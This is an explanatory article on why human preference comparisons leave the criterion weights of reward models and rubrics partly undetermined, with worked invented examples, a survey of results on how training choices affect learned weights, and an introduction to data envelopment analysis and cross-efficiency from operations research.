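# Choosing among equally fitting value weightings when ranking AI outputs

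## Scoring AI outputs by weighted criteria

A common way to rank a language model's answers to a question is to score each answer on several criteria, such as correctness, clarity and caution, multiply each score by a weight that sets how much the criterion counts, and add up the results. Developers can derive the weights from human judgment by showing people pairs of answers, recording which answer each person prefers, and looking for weights that reproduce those preferences. Often many sets of weights do so equally well, and two sets that match every recorded preference can still rank new answers differently. Operations researchers, who study organisational decisions mathematically, found the same ambiguity when comparing the efficiency of organisations such as bank branches. They have three rules for resolving it, called the benevolent, aggressive and neutral rules.

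### Reward models and the comparisons behind them

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, which should be higher for outputs that people like better. An evaluator is anything that judges outputs, such as a reward model, a human rater, or a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The difference rarely matters for ranking, since each output can end up with a score either way.

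Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique best known from the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the technique into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample outputs from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to adjust the language model. RLHF uses human preferences because many outputs can't be marked right or wrong. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can say which is better even though neither is the correct answer.

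The raw material is comparison data. A person sees a prompt with two outputs and picks one, and the dataset stores the pair as a chosen and a rejected output. This overall preference doesn't show which quality decided the choice, but some datasets also record judgments on separate criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them. In MultiPref, four people judge each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gives an overall preference. In HUMAINE, from which the paper uses more than 51,000 comparisons, people record an overall winner and a winner or tie on each of four criteria, which are roughly task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety.

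To get from choices to scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If outputs $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are each preferred with a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's probability to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, and comparison data cannot reveal the constant. The choice of constant is harmless because it cannot change the order of any two outputs, but a choice among weights that fit the data equally well can.

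### What developers do with the score

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) lists the usual jobs of a reward model: general evaluation, best-of-N sampling, and rewards for training.

In evaluation, a developer scores a batch of outputs and sorts them. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. According to Lambert, the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which use extra computation to get a better answer. Because best-of-N sampling returns only the top output, a change of weights affects what the user sees only if it changes which output ranks first.

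Training uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The developer adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its outputs, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a small judge model as the source of reward and raised the trained model's score on a set of science questions from 0.232 to 0.643.

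### The weighted score

A criterion is one quality on which an output is scored. Suppose there are three, and an output $x$ has the scores $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each between 0 and 1. Its weighted score is

$$U(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3, \qquad w_1, w_2, w_3 \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

The list $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ is a weighting. Because no weight is negative, doing better on a criterion never lowers the total. Making the weights add up to 1 only fixes the scale, since doubling all three would double every score without changing any ranking. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because they determine how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 0.25 on clarity, an output that loses 0.1 in correctness needs to gain 0.2 in clarity to keep the same total.

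Scores of this kind are used in several places, including reward models with several heads. A head is a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a number. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model with five heads, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Each head gives a score from 1 to 5 and was trained to predict marks given by two larger language models. The reward is the plain average of the five scores, so each criterion has a weight of one fifth. Wang and colleagues fixed these weights by design, and contrast their average with an earlier reward model that learns how to combine its heads. Other designs leave the weights adjustable. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) puts the heads on the answering model itself,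 and raising the weight on engagement made mathematics answers more engaging but modestly less accurate.

Rubrics also use weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria written in ordinary language. The reward is typically a weighted sum of the scores on those criteria. *HealthBench*, a test of medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians. For a conversation about starting insulin, one criterion, worth 5 points, is that the answer explains why the patient needs it. For training, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) gives each question its own rubric, with item weights that add up to 1. A judge model marks every item 0 or 1, so an answer that satisfies items worth 0.5 and 0.2 and misses the rest scores 0.7.

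A rubric's weights fairly often come from a language model. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes asking a model directly for numerical weights as the natural approach. As a refinement, it proposes asking the model which criterion in each pair is more important, then computing the weights from the answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on checklists in medicine and science, and left learning a continuous weight for each criterion to future work.

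Benchmark indices apply the same arithmetic to whole models instead of single outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* groups nine tests into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and weights each category at 25%. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Rounding and one frozen component account for such small gaps.

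The firm that chose this equal split uses other weights elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* reuses many of the tests in indexes for particular professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in that field's work. AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows that run across several business applications, counts for 5% of the legal index and 35% of the strategy and operations index. A one-point gain on that test therefore adds seven times as much to a model's strategy and operations score as to its legal score.

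### Weights fitted to people's comparisons

In most of these examples, a designer or a language model sets the weights. Human comparisons can set them instead, as in *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese retailer JD.com. It splits the quality of commercial writing into 37 abilities. Three language models scored each response from 0 to 10 on the abilities relevant to its task, except for the few with a definite answer, which a program checked. Retail practitioners then compared pairs of responses, and the main experiments used only the pairs on which all the annotators agreed.

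The fitting step looks for non-negative weights under which the preferred response wins by a clear margin. If $\Delta$ is the list of differences between the two responses' ability scores, after some rescaling, a pair adds

$$\max(0,\; 1 - w \cdot \Delta)^2$$

to the total penalty. A pair costs nothing once the preferred response leads by 1 or more, and costs increasingly much as it falls behind. The procedure picks the weights with the smallest total penalty and afterwards rescales them to add up to 1. On queries outside the fitting data, the resulting scores agreed with the practitioners on 89.0% of pairs, against 82.5% for equal weights on the same ability scores. That seems to me to be the interesting comparison, since it isolates the weights from everything else.

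Liang and colleagues' final weights agreed with only 90.4% of the comparisons used to fit them. So with real data, a weighting "agrees with the people" if it reproduces their comparisons as well as any other weighting does.

Adding up weighted scores assumes that people judge this way. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that, for some evaluators, the error of any linear fit is as large as that of random guessing, up to a constant factor. A weighted sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which designers sometimes don't allow. In AutomationBench-AA, for example, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the model violates a guardrail, however many of the task's objectives it completed.

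The criterion scores can also be unreliable. Pan and colleagues used each MultiPref rater's judgments on the three criteria to predict which output that rater would prefer overall, but only where one output was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. These predictions contradicted the rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases. When they used the average judgments of the other three raters instead, the predictions contradicted it in 28.8% of the same comparisons.

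### Six outputs and an open question

Neither problem arises in this invented case, because people judge by a weighted sum and everyone accepts the criterion scores. In comparisons so far, people preferred output P to Q and P to R. Outputs X, Y and Z are new, and nobody has compared them. The last column gives each output's weighted score, using the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Output | Correctness | Clarity | Caution | Weighted score |
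|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

P scores higher than Q and higher than R, so this weighting agrees with both comparisons. For the new outputs the arithmetic is:

- $U(X) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.55$
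- $U(Y) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.60$
- $U(Z) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.50$

Y ranks first, X second and Z third, so best-of-N sampling over these three would return Y. But the weighting (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) also fits both comparisons, and under it X ranks first, with 0.76 against 0.53 for Y.

Written rubrics can also leave the choice of weights open. Pan and colleagues give the example of a rubric that marks two answers to a question about getting to campus pass or fail on four criteria. One answer meets the first two by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The other meets the last two by recommending a single option and staying within twelve words. If the first two criteria weigh 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. The rubric also permits the reverse weights, which make the shorter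 answer win by the same margin.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most existing methods for learning a reward from feedback arbitrarily pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. They object that nothing justifies that choice and that the methods don't estimate the loss if it is wrong. In the invented case, several weightings fit people's comparisons of P, Q and R equally well, so an arbitrary pick could rank either X or Y first among X, Y and Z.

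## Why preference data leave the weights open

### From comparisons to a set of weightings

Each recorded comparison rules out some weightings. In the invented case people preferred P to Q, so a weighting that reproduces their choice must score P at least as high as Q. The two outputs differ on only two criteria: P is 0.2 higher on correctness and 0.2 lower on clarity. This gives

$$U(P) - U(Q) = 0.2w_1 - 0.2w_2 \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_1 \ge w_2$$

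P is also 0.2 higher than R on correctness and 0.2 lower on caution, so the preference for P over R gives $w_1 \ge w_3$. Together, the two comparisons imply only that correctness weighs at least as much as clarity and at least as much as caution.

A weighting that satisfies both inequalities is a compatible weighting, and all of them together form the compatible set. Since the three weights add up to 1, each weighting is a point in a triangle whose corners put all the weight on one criterion. The compatible set is the third of that triangle in which no criterion outweighs correctness. It has four sides, one for each of the conditions $w_1 \ge w_2$, $w_1 \ge w_3$, $w_2 \ge 0$ and $w_3 \ge 0$. Two sides meet at a corner, so turning two conditions at a time into equations gives the corners:

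- $w_2 = 0$ and $w_3 = 0$ give (1, 0, 0).
- $w_1 = w_2$ and $w_3 = 0$ give (1/2, 1/2, 0).
- $w_1 = w_3$ and $w_2 = 0$ give (1/2, 0, 1/2).
- $w_1 = w_2$ and $w_1 = w_3$ give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The remaining pairs of equations put all the weight on either clarity or caution, which contradicts one of the comparisons. The four corners are the extreme weightings. At every corner except (1, 0, 0), P ties with Q, R or both. Ties count as agreement here because a tiny shift of weight towards correctness would put P ahead in each of them.

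The new outputs X, Y and Z score as follows at the corners:

| Extreme weighting | X | Y | Z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | X |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Y |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Z |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.53 | Y |

Checking the corners of the compatible set is enough to tell whether the comparisons determine the ranking of a new pair. One output's lead over another is a weighted sum of fixed numbers, so its largest and smallest values over the set occur at corners. An output that leads at all four corners therefore leads under every compatible weighting. For example, an output with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 always beats one with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, although nobody has compared them. The comparisons do not determine the ranking of any pair among X, Y and Z.

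A developer who drew a weighting uniformly at random from the compatible set would rank X first 56.7% of the time, Y 29.8% and Z 13.5%. Even a small change in the weights can alter the result. Y wins under the weighting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but moving 0.1 from clarity to caution makes all three outputs tie at 0.55.

More comparisons can shrink the set. Lazzati and Metelli describe the general case, in which each piece of feedback limits the reward to some set, and the rewards that fit all the feedback are those in every set. But a new comparison helps only if it rules out some of the remaining weightings. A thousand more people who prefer P to Q would leave the four corners unchanged, whereas a single preference for Y over X would remove (1, 0, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this idea to robots, proposing that a robot find the features that a person's teaching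 has left underspecified and ask preference questions about them.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Weightings that fit the preference data equally well can still rank answers differently, so switching from one to another can do damage by changing which answer a user receives. Rescaling a weighting is harmless because every ranking stays the same.

Even then, how much the choice of weighting matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer only needs the best of P, Q and R, any compatible weighting will do, because P is at least tied for first under all of them. The choice starts to matter when the developer has to score X, Y and Z.

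Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turn this observation into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards would produce exactly the same data, so that even unlimited data cannot single out the true one. Under their test, the ambiguity is tolerable if all of those rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. If they don't, collecting more data of the same kind won't fix the problem.

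Their theorems concern an agent that acts over many steps and a person who compares stretches of its behaviour by total reward. Even if the person never makes a mistake, unlimited comparisons are not enough to distinguish a reward from the same reward multiplied by a positive constant. In some environments, many more rewards are indistinguishable, because any two that put events in the same order and agree on which events are worth zero produce identical comparisons.

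Mistakes can make a person's choices more informative about the reward. Suppose the person errs more often when the two reward totals are close, in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes and to a known degree. Unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour then determine the reward completely, except for events that can never happen. This is because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the totals are, whereas flawless choices show only which is larger. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as well as on unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody will realistically have an error-free model of human choice.

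*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives a small example of ambiguity that stays harmful even with unlimited data. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of a win and a loss worth −10. A person who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11 and −0.5 if it is worth 9, so these comparisons are enough to pick the best outcome but not to decide whether to gamble.

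Knox and colleagues also show that the additive constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of single answers, can change which behavior is best in tasks with many steps. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't change how stretches of equal length compare, but each step now has a reward of +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

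A change of setting between learning and use can have a similar effect. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, a reward learned in one environment can take essentially any value in another wherever actions have different consequences there. The proof assumes that rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. Lazzati and Metelli object that the test is all-or-nothing, since it flags a problem whether a wrong reward would do a little harm or a lot.

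### Noisy comparisons

Real comparisons conflict, and usually no weighting reproduces all of them. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by predicting how often people choose each output. But weighted scores never differ by more than 1, which would cap every predicted probability at about 73%. People are often more consistent than that, so the model needs a scale $s$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(U(i) - U(j))}}$$

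When $s$ is small, choices are close to coin flips, and when it is large, the higher-scoring output is nearly always chosen. Fitting the model means finding the weights and scale that make the recorded choices most probable. Because all outputs share the same weights, comparisons of some outputs give information about others. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) notes that this can work even when no chain of comparisons connects them.

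The choices depend only on the products $sw_1$, $sw_2$ and $sw_3$. As *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains, requiring the weights to add up to 1 separates them from the scale. According to the paper, unlimited noisy choices then determine both the weights and the scale exactly when the differences between the compared outputs span all the criteria, meaning that any change in the products alters the predicted choice for at least one compared pair.

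P, Q and R don't meet this condition. Each one's criterion scores add up to 1.7, so comparing them never shows how much people value an improvement on all three criteria at once. Suppose the true weighting is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with a scale of 25. People then choose P over Q 73% of the time and P over R 82% of the time. The weighting (0.75, 0.25, 0) with a scale of 10 predicts exactly the same percentages, but it ranks X first, while the true weighting ranks Y first. Asking people to compare Q with R would add no information, because the gap between them follows from the other two gaps.

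Comparing P with an output T that scores 0.5 on every criterion would distinguish the two weightings. People who make mistakes would choose P 92% of the time under the true weighting, but only 82% of the time under (0.75, 0.25, 0) with its scale of 10. A flawless judge would choose P whatever the weights, because P is at least as good as T on every criterion. The difference therefore comes from the error rate, an effect that Skalse and colleagues describe.

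Even when the condition holds and the best fit is unique, other weightings fit almost as well if the number of comparisons is limited. Suppose the scale is known to be 25 and 20 people compare each pair. P wins 15 times against Q and 16 times against R. The best-fitting weighting is about (0.50, 0.28, 0.22), which ranks Y first. The weighting (0.57, 0.26, 0.17) ranks X first and fits almost as well. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the recorded choices is 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for the best fit.

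Strictly speaking, the compatible set then has a single member, but the other weightings have not been refuted. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose fit falls within a small tolerance of the best. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that such sets are large in practice and that a feature's importance varies substantially among their members.

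A small change in weights can leave most comparisons unchanged. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains language models to put into words what another model's internal activations represent. For each of 30,000 inputs, the paper used different weighted rewards to select a chosen and a rejected text from eight candidates. Two neighbouring settings of the weights selected the same pair on 97.8% of the inputs where both could select one, so anyone trying to work out which setting had produced the pairs would have to rely on the remaining 2.2%. A larger change, replacing the reward's components altogether, cut the agreement to as little as 14.2%.

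### What training chooses when the data fit perfectly

When a weighting scores the preferred output strictly higher in every comparison, the data are separable and the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best fit. Suppose everyone prefers P to Q and P to R. Under the weighting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the predicted probability that P beats Q is 73% at a scale of 25 and 99.995% at a scale of 250. Raising the scale always improves the fit, both for this weighting and for every other that puts P strictly ahead. All of them approach a perfect fit as the scale grows, so the quality of fit can't determine the scale or, in the limit, distinguish between the weightings.

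Something else has to choose, and I'll call an extra objective that does this a secondary goal.

One common secondary goal is the largest margin, which makes the narrowest lead as wide as possible. In the example it means solving

$$\max_{w}\; \min\{0.2(w_1 - w_2),\; 0.2(w_1 - w_3)\}$$

Both differences are largest when correctness has all the weight, so the chosen weighting is (1, 0, 0), and P leads by 0.2 in both comparisons. This weighting ignores clarity and caution entirely, although people have shown only that correctness weighs at least as much as the other criteria.

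Standard training can favour a large margin without anyone asking for it. Fitting Bradley-Terry weights is a special case of logistic regression, a basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed what happens when gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error, fits such a model to separable data. They proved that after $t$ steps the weights have the form

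$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest list of weights that gives every comparison a lead of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, so the direction of the weights approaches that of $\hat{w}$ from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. The reason is that as the weights grow, the error on comfortable comparisons shrinks fastest, and the narrowest leads end up driving almost all of the adjustment.

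Training approaches the largest-margin direction very slowly, though. Soudry and colleagues show that the error falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the distance to that direction usually falls only in proportion to $1/\log t$. By those rates, going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the error by a factor of 1,000 but the distance only by half. A developer who stops when the error looks negligible may end up with a direction that is still some way from the largest-margin one and depends on where training started.

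The theorem also allows negative weights. If they are allowed in the example, the largest-margin direction is (2, −1, −1), because lowering the weight on clarity widens P's lead over Q and lowering the weight on caution widens P's lead over R. A reward model with these weights would penalise clarity and caution. If the developer resets negative weights to zero after every training step, the weights move toward the direction (1, 0, 0) instead. In other settings, a negative weight may be sensible. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights on 87 attributes to preference labels and identifies the most important attributes by the absolute value of their weights.

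Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, can also change their direction. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, adapts the step size for each weight separately. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) studied a version that uses all the data at every step. Adam includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, set by default to $10^{-8}$ in the software library PyTorch. When this constant is small enough, Adam first comes close to maximising the margin relative to the largest single weight, and approaches the direction that gradient descent favours only much later. If the example's weights could take either sign, they would point towards (1, −1, −1) before turning towards (2, −1, −1). Fan and Szepesvári find that the later turn can improve or worsen predictions on new data.

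Even the number of examples per training step can affect the weights. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam converges to a different weight direction when it uses one example at a time than when it uses the full dataset. Developers usually choose settings like this for speed or stability, but these settings also help determine the reward model's value weighting.

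Maximum entropy is a secondary goal that pulls the other way. It picks the compatible weighting that spreads weight most evenly, by maximising

$$-\sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

In the example, maximum entropy gives equal weights, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The usual argument for this rule is that it adds no emphasis the data don't require. But equal weights are at a corner of the compatible set, so maximum entropy is not a rule that picks from the middle. At this corner P ties with Q and R, so the model predicts that people would be indifferent between P and each of the others, even though their comparisons showed a clear preference.

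| Secondary goal | Weights or direction | Order of the new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin, no negative weights | (1, 0, 0) | X, then Y and Z tied |
| Largest margin as in gradient descent, signs free | (2, −1, −1) | X, Z, Y |
| Largest margin as in early Adam, signs free | (1, −1, −1) | X, Z, Y |
| Maximum entropy | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Y, Z, X |

Developers often use equal weights without consulting any comparisons. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) says that existing rubric-based judges typically give each of $K$ criteria a weight of $1/K$. However, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much higher a judge model scores answers that truly meet a criterion than answers that don't. A criterion's influence on the average reward is its weight multiplied by this gap.

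With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, the gap averaged about 22 points on the judge's raw scale, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gap is one standard deviation above the average therefore has roughly two and a half times the influence of one whose gap is one standard deviation below. Equalising the gaps to correct this imbalance made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction magnifies the noise in criteria with small gaps.

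The choice of weights affects the model that a developer trains on the score. *Not All Criteria Matter* compared equal weights with weights derived from a language model's judgments of importance. The importance-based weights raised agreement with pairwise preferences by up to 5.79%. Training a small Qwen model with these weights improved its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by 40.87% over the starting model, compared with 14.12% for equal weights.

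### Evidence from trained reward models

Most reward models are large neural networks with no explicit list of criteria, so researchers cannot draw the set of weightings that fit the data. They can still train several models on the same data and check whether the models agree.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models that differed only in their random seeds, on an unusually large scale for the time. They trained T5 language models from scratch in three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They made five versions of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely varied across seeds. For summaries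 of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The models disagreed much more about which output was best. Given 16 candidates, two reward models built on different pretraining seeds picked different outputs more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. This was true at every model size, though all the T5 models are small and old by current standards. Eisenstein and colleagues then trained a language model against one of the reward models. As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank its outputs, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak.

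Unlike a random seed, the choice of base model systematically influences which values a reward model favors, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

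Those ten models could have differed for many reasons, so the team also trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings, and found the same gap. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest early on, then narrowed until about a third of the way through training. Larger datasets reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. Reward models built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models at 100,000 comparisons.

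Christian and colleagues also found a marked gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too. These experiments suggest that a large reward model's starting point often still affects it after realistic amounts of data and training, unlike in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, where a linear model's starting point eventually stops mattering.

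Two reward models can also rank every output identically and still have different effects in training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They made a copy that ranked all outputs the same way but put their scores closer together, so both were 100% accurate. With all reward models on a common overall scale, the variance of the rewards across the starting model's own outputs was 0.256 for the original and 0.111 for the copy. They also trained five ordinary reward models on comparisons. These ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of such outputs correctly but had higher variances, between 0.314 and 0.630.

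Razin and colleagues then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia with each reward. The perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy, although these estimates are rough because there were so few reward models. The inaccurate rewards lose their advantage with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under them and can fall.

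According to their theory, training starts slowly when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a language model is likely to produce. Such scores give training little direction, and the minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores shrinks.

The compatible weightings (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) both rank P first, Q second and R third, but the variance of the three scores is about ten times as large under (0.9, 0.1, 0). Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, so this difference doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling over P, Q and R. It could, however, affect how fast the language model improves during training.

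## The benevolent and aggressive rules in efficiency analysis

### Letting each unit choose its weights

Efficiency analysis compares organisations, called units, that do the same kind of work, such as schools, hospitals or bank branches. Each unit turns inputs, such as teachers' hours, into outputs, such as test results, and an efficient unit produces a lot of output from little input. When there are several inputs and outputs, the comparison needs weights. Usually nobody has compared the units by hand, so the analyst has only their performance figures to work from.

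In *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) proposed the method now known as data envelopment analysis (DEA), which gets weights from those figures. They intended it for public programmes. In Follow Through, a US federal education programme, a school's outputs could include arithmetic scores, psychological tests of children's attitudes, and physical skills such as treading water. Treading water has no market price, so it is hard to say how much of it would make up for a lower arithmetic score.

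DEA avoids that question by giving each unit the weights that suit it best. Suppose unit $j$ has inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$, each a list of numbers. With input weights $v$ and output weights $u$, its efficiency is the ratio of its weighted outputs to its weighted inputs. To score unit $d$, the analyst solves

$$\max_{u,v}\; \frac{u \cdot y_d}{v \cdot x_d} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{u \cdot y_j}{v \cdot x_j} \le 1 \;\text{ for every unit } j, \qquad u, v \ge 0$$

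The cap of 1 applies to every unit, including $d$, so a unit can score 1 only if some set of weights gives no other unit a higher score. If it scores below 1, its managers can't blame the weights, because no other weights that respect the cap would raise its score.

Ratios are awkward to optimise, but Charnes and colleagues show that the problem reduces to a linear program, which computers solve easily. As before, the overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, so the analyst can fix unit $d$'s weighted input at 1 and maximise its weighted output:

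$$\max_{u,v}\; u \cdot y_d \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot x_d = 1, \qquad u \cdot y_j \le v \cdot x_j \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad u, v \ge 0$$

Take four invented units that each use 1 of a single input to make two outputs. The input weight is then always 1, and a unit's score is just its weighted output. Unit B makes 4 of each output, so its program is to maximise $4u_1 + 4u_2$ while keeping all four units at or below 1:

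$$u_1 + 5u_2 \le 1 \;\text{(A)}, \quad 4u_1 + 4u_2 \le 1 \;\text{(B)}, \quad 5u_1 + u_2 \le 1 \;\text{(C)}, \quad 2u_1 + u_2 \le 1 \;\text{(D)}$$

B scores 1 whenever its two weights add up to 0.25, and the caps on A and C keep each weight at or below 0.1875. B can therefore use any weights on the line segment from (0.0625, 0.1875) to (0.1875, 0.0625). The same reasoning gives the ranges for the other units.

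| Unit | Output 1 | Output 2 | Own score | Weights that give this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | (0, 0.2) to (0.0625, 0.1875) |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | (0.0625, 0.1875) to (0.1875, 0.0625) |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | (0.1875, 0.0625) to (0.2, 0) |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.4375 | (0.1875, 0.0625) only |

### Scoring each unit with the others' weights

DEA alone can't rank A, B and C, since all three score 1. It can also give a unit a high score by putting no weight on whatever the unit does badly. A, for example, scores 1 with no weight on the first output.

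In 1986 Sexton, Silkman and Hogan proposed scoring each unit with the other units' weights as well. If unit $d$ has the weights $u_d$ and $v_d$, then unit $j$'s cross-efficiency under those weights is

$$E_{dj} = \frac{u_d \cdot y_j}{v_d \cdot x_j}$$

These numbers fill a square table, the cross-efficiency matrix, with a row for each unit's weights and a column for each unit scored. The diagonal holds the units' own DEA scores. The average of a column is that unit's final score, and analysts rank the units by it:

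$$\bar{E}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} E_{dj}$$

Some analysts leave the unit's score for itself out of the average.

Doyle and Green (1994), in *Efficiency and cross-efficiency in DEA*, interpret cross-efficiency as appraisal by peers, in contrast to the self-appraisal of ordinary DEA. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2008), in *The DEA Game Cross-Efficiency Model and Its Nash Equilibrium*, recount that Doyle and Green thought it more democratic than having an outsider impose the weights. Appa, Argyris and Williams (2006), in *A methodology for cross-evaluation in DEA*, report that the UK's Department for Education and Skills was considering using the method to measure school performance.

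Peer scores also help find units whose high DEA scores depend on unusual weights. Doyle and Green's "maverick index" is the gap between a unit's own score and its average peer score, divided by that average. A unit that scores 1 with its own weights but averages 0.5 with its peers' weights has an index of 1.

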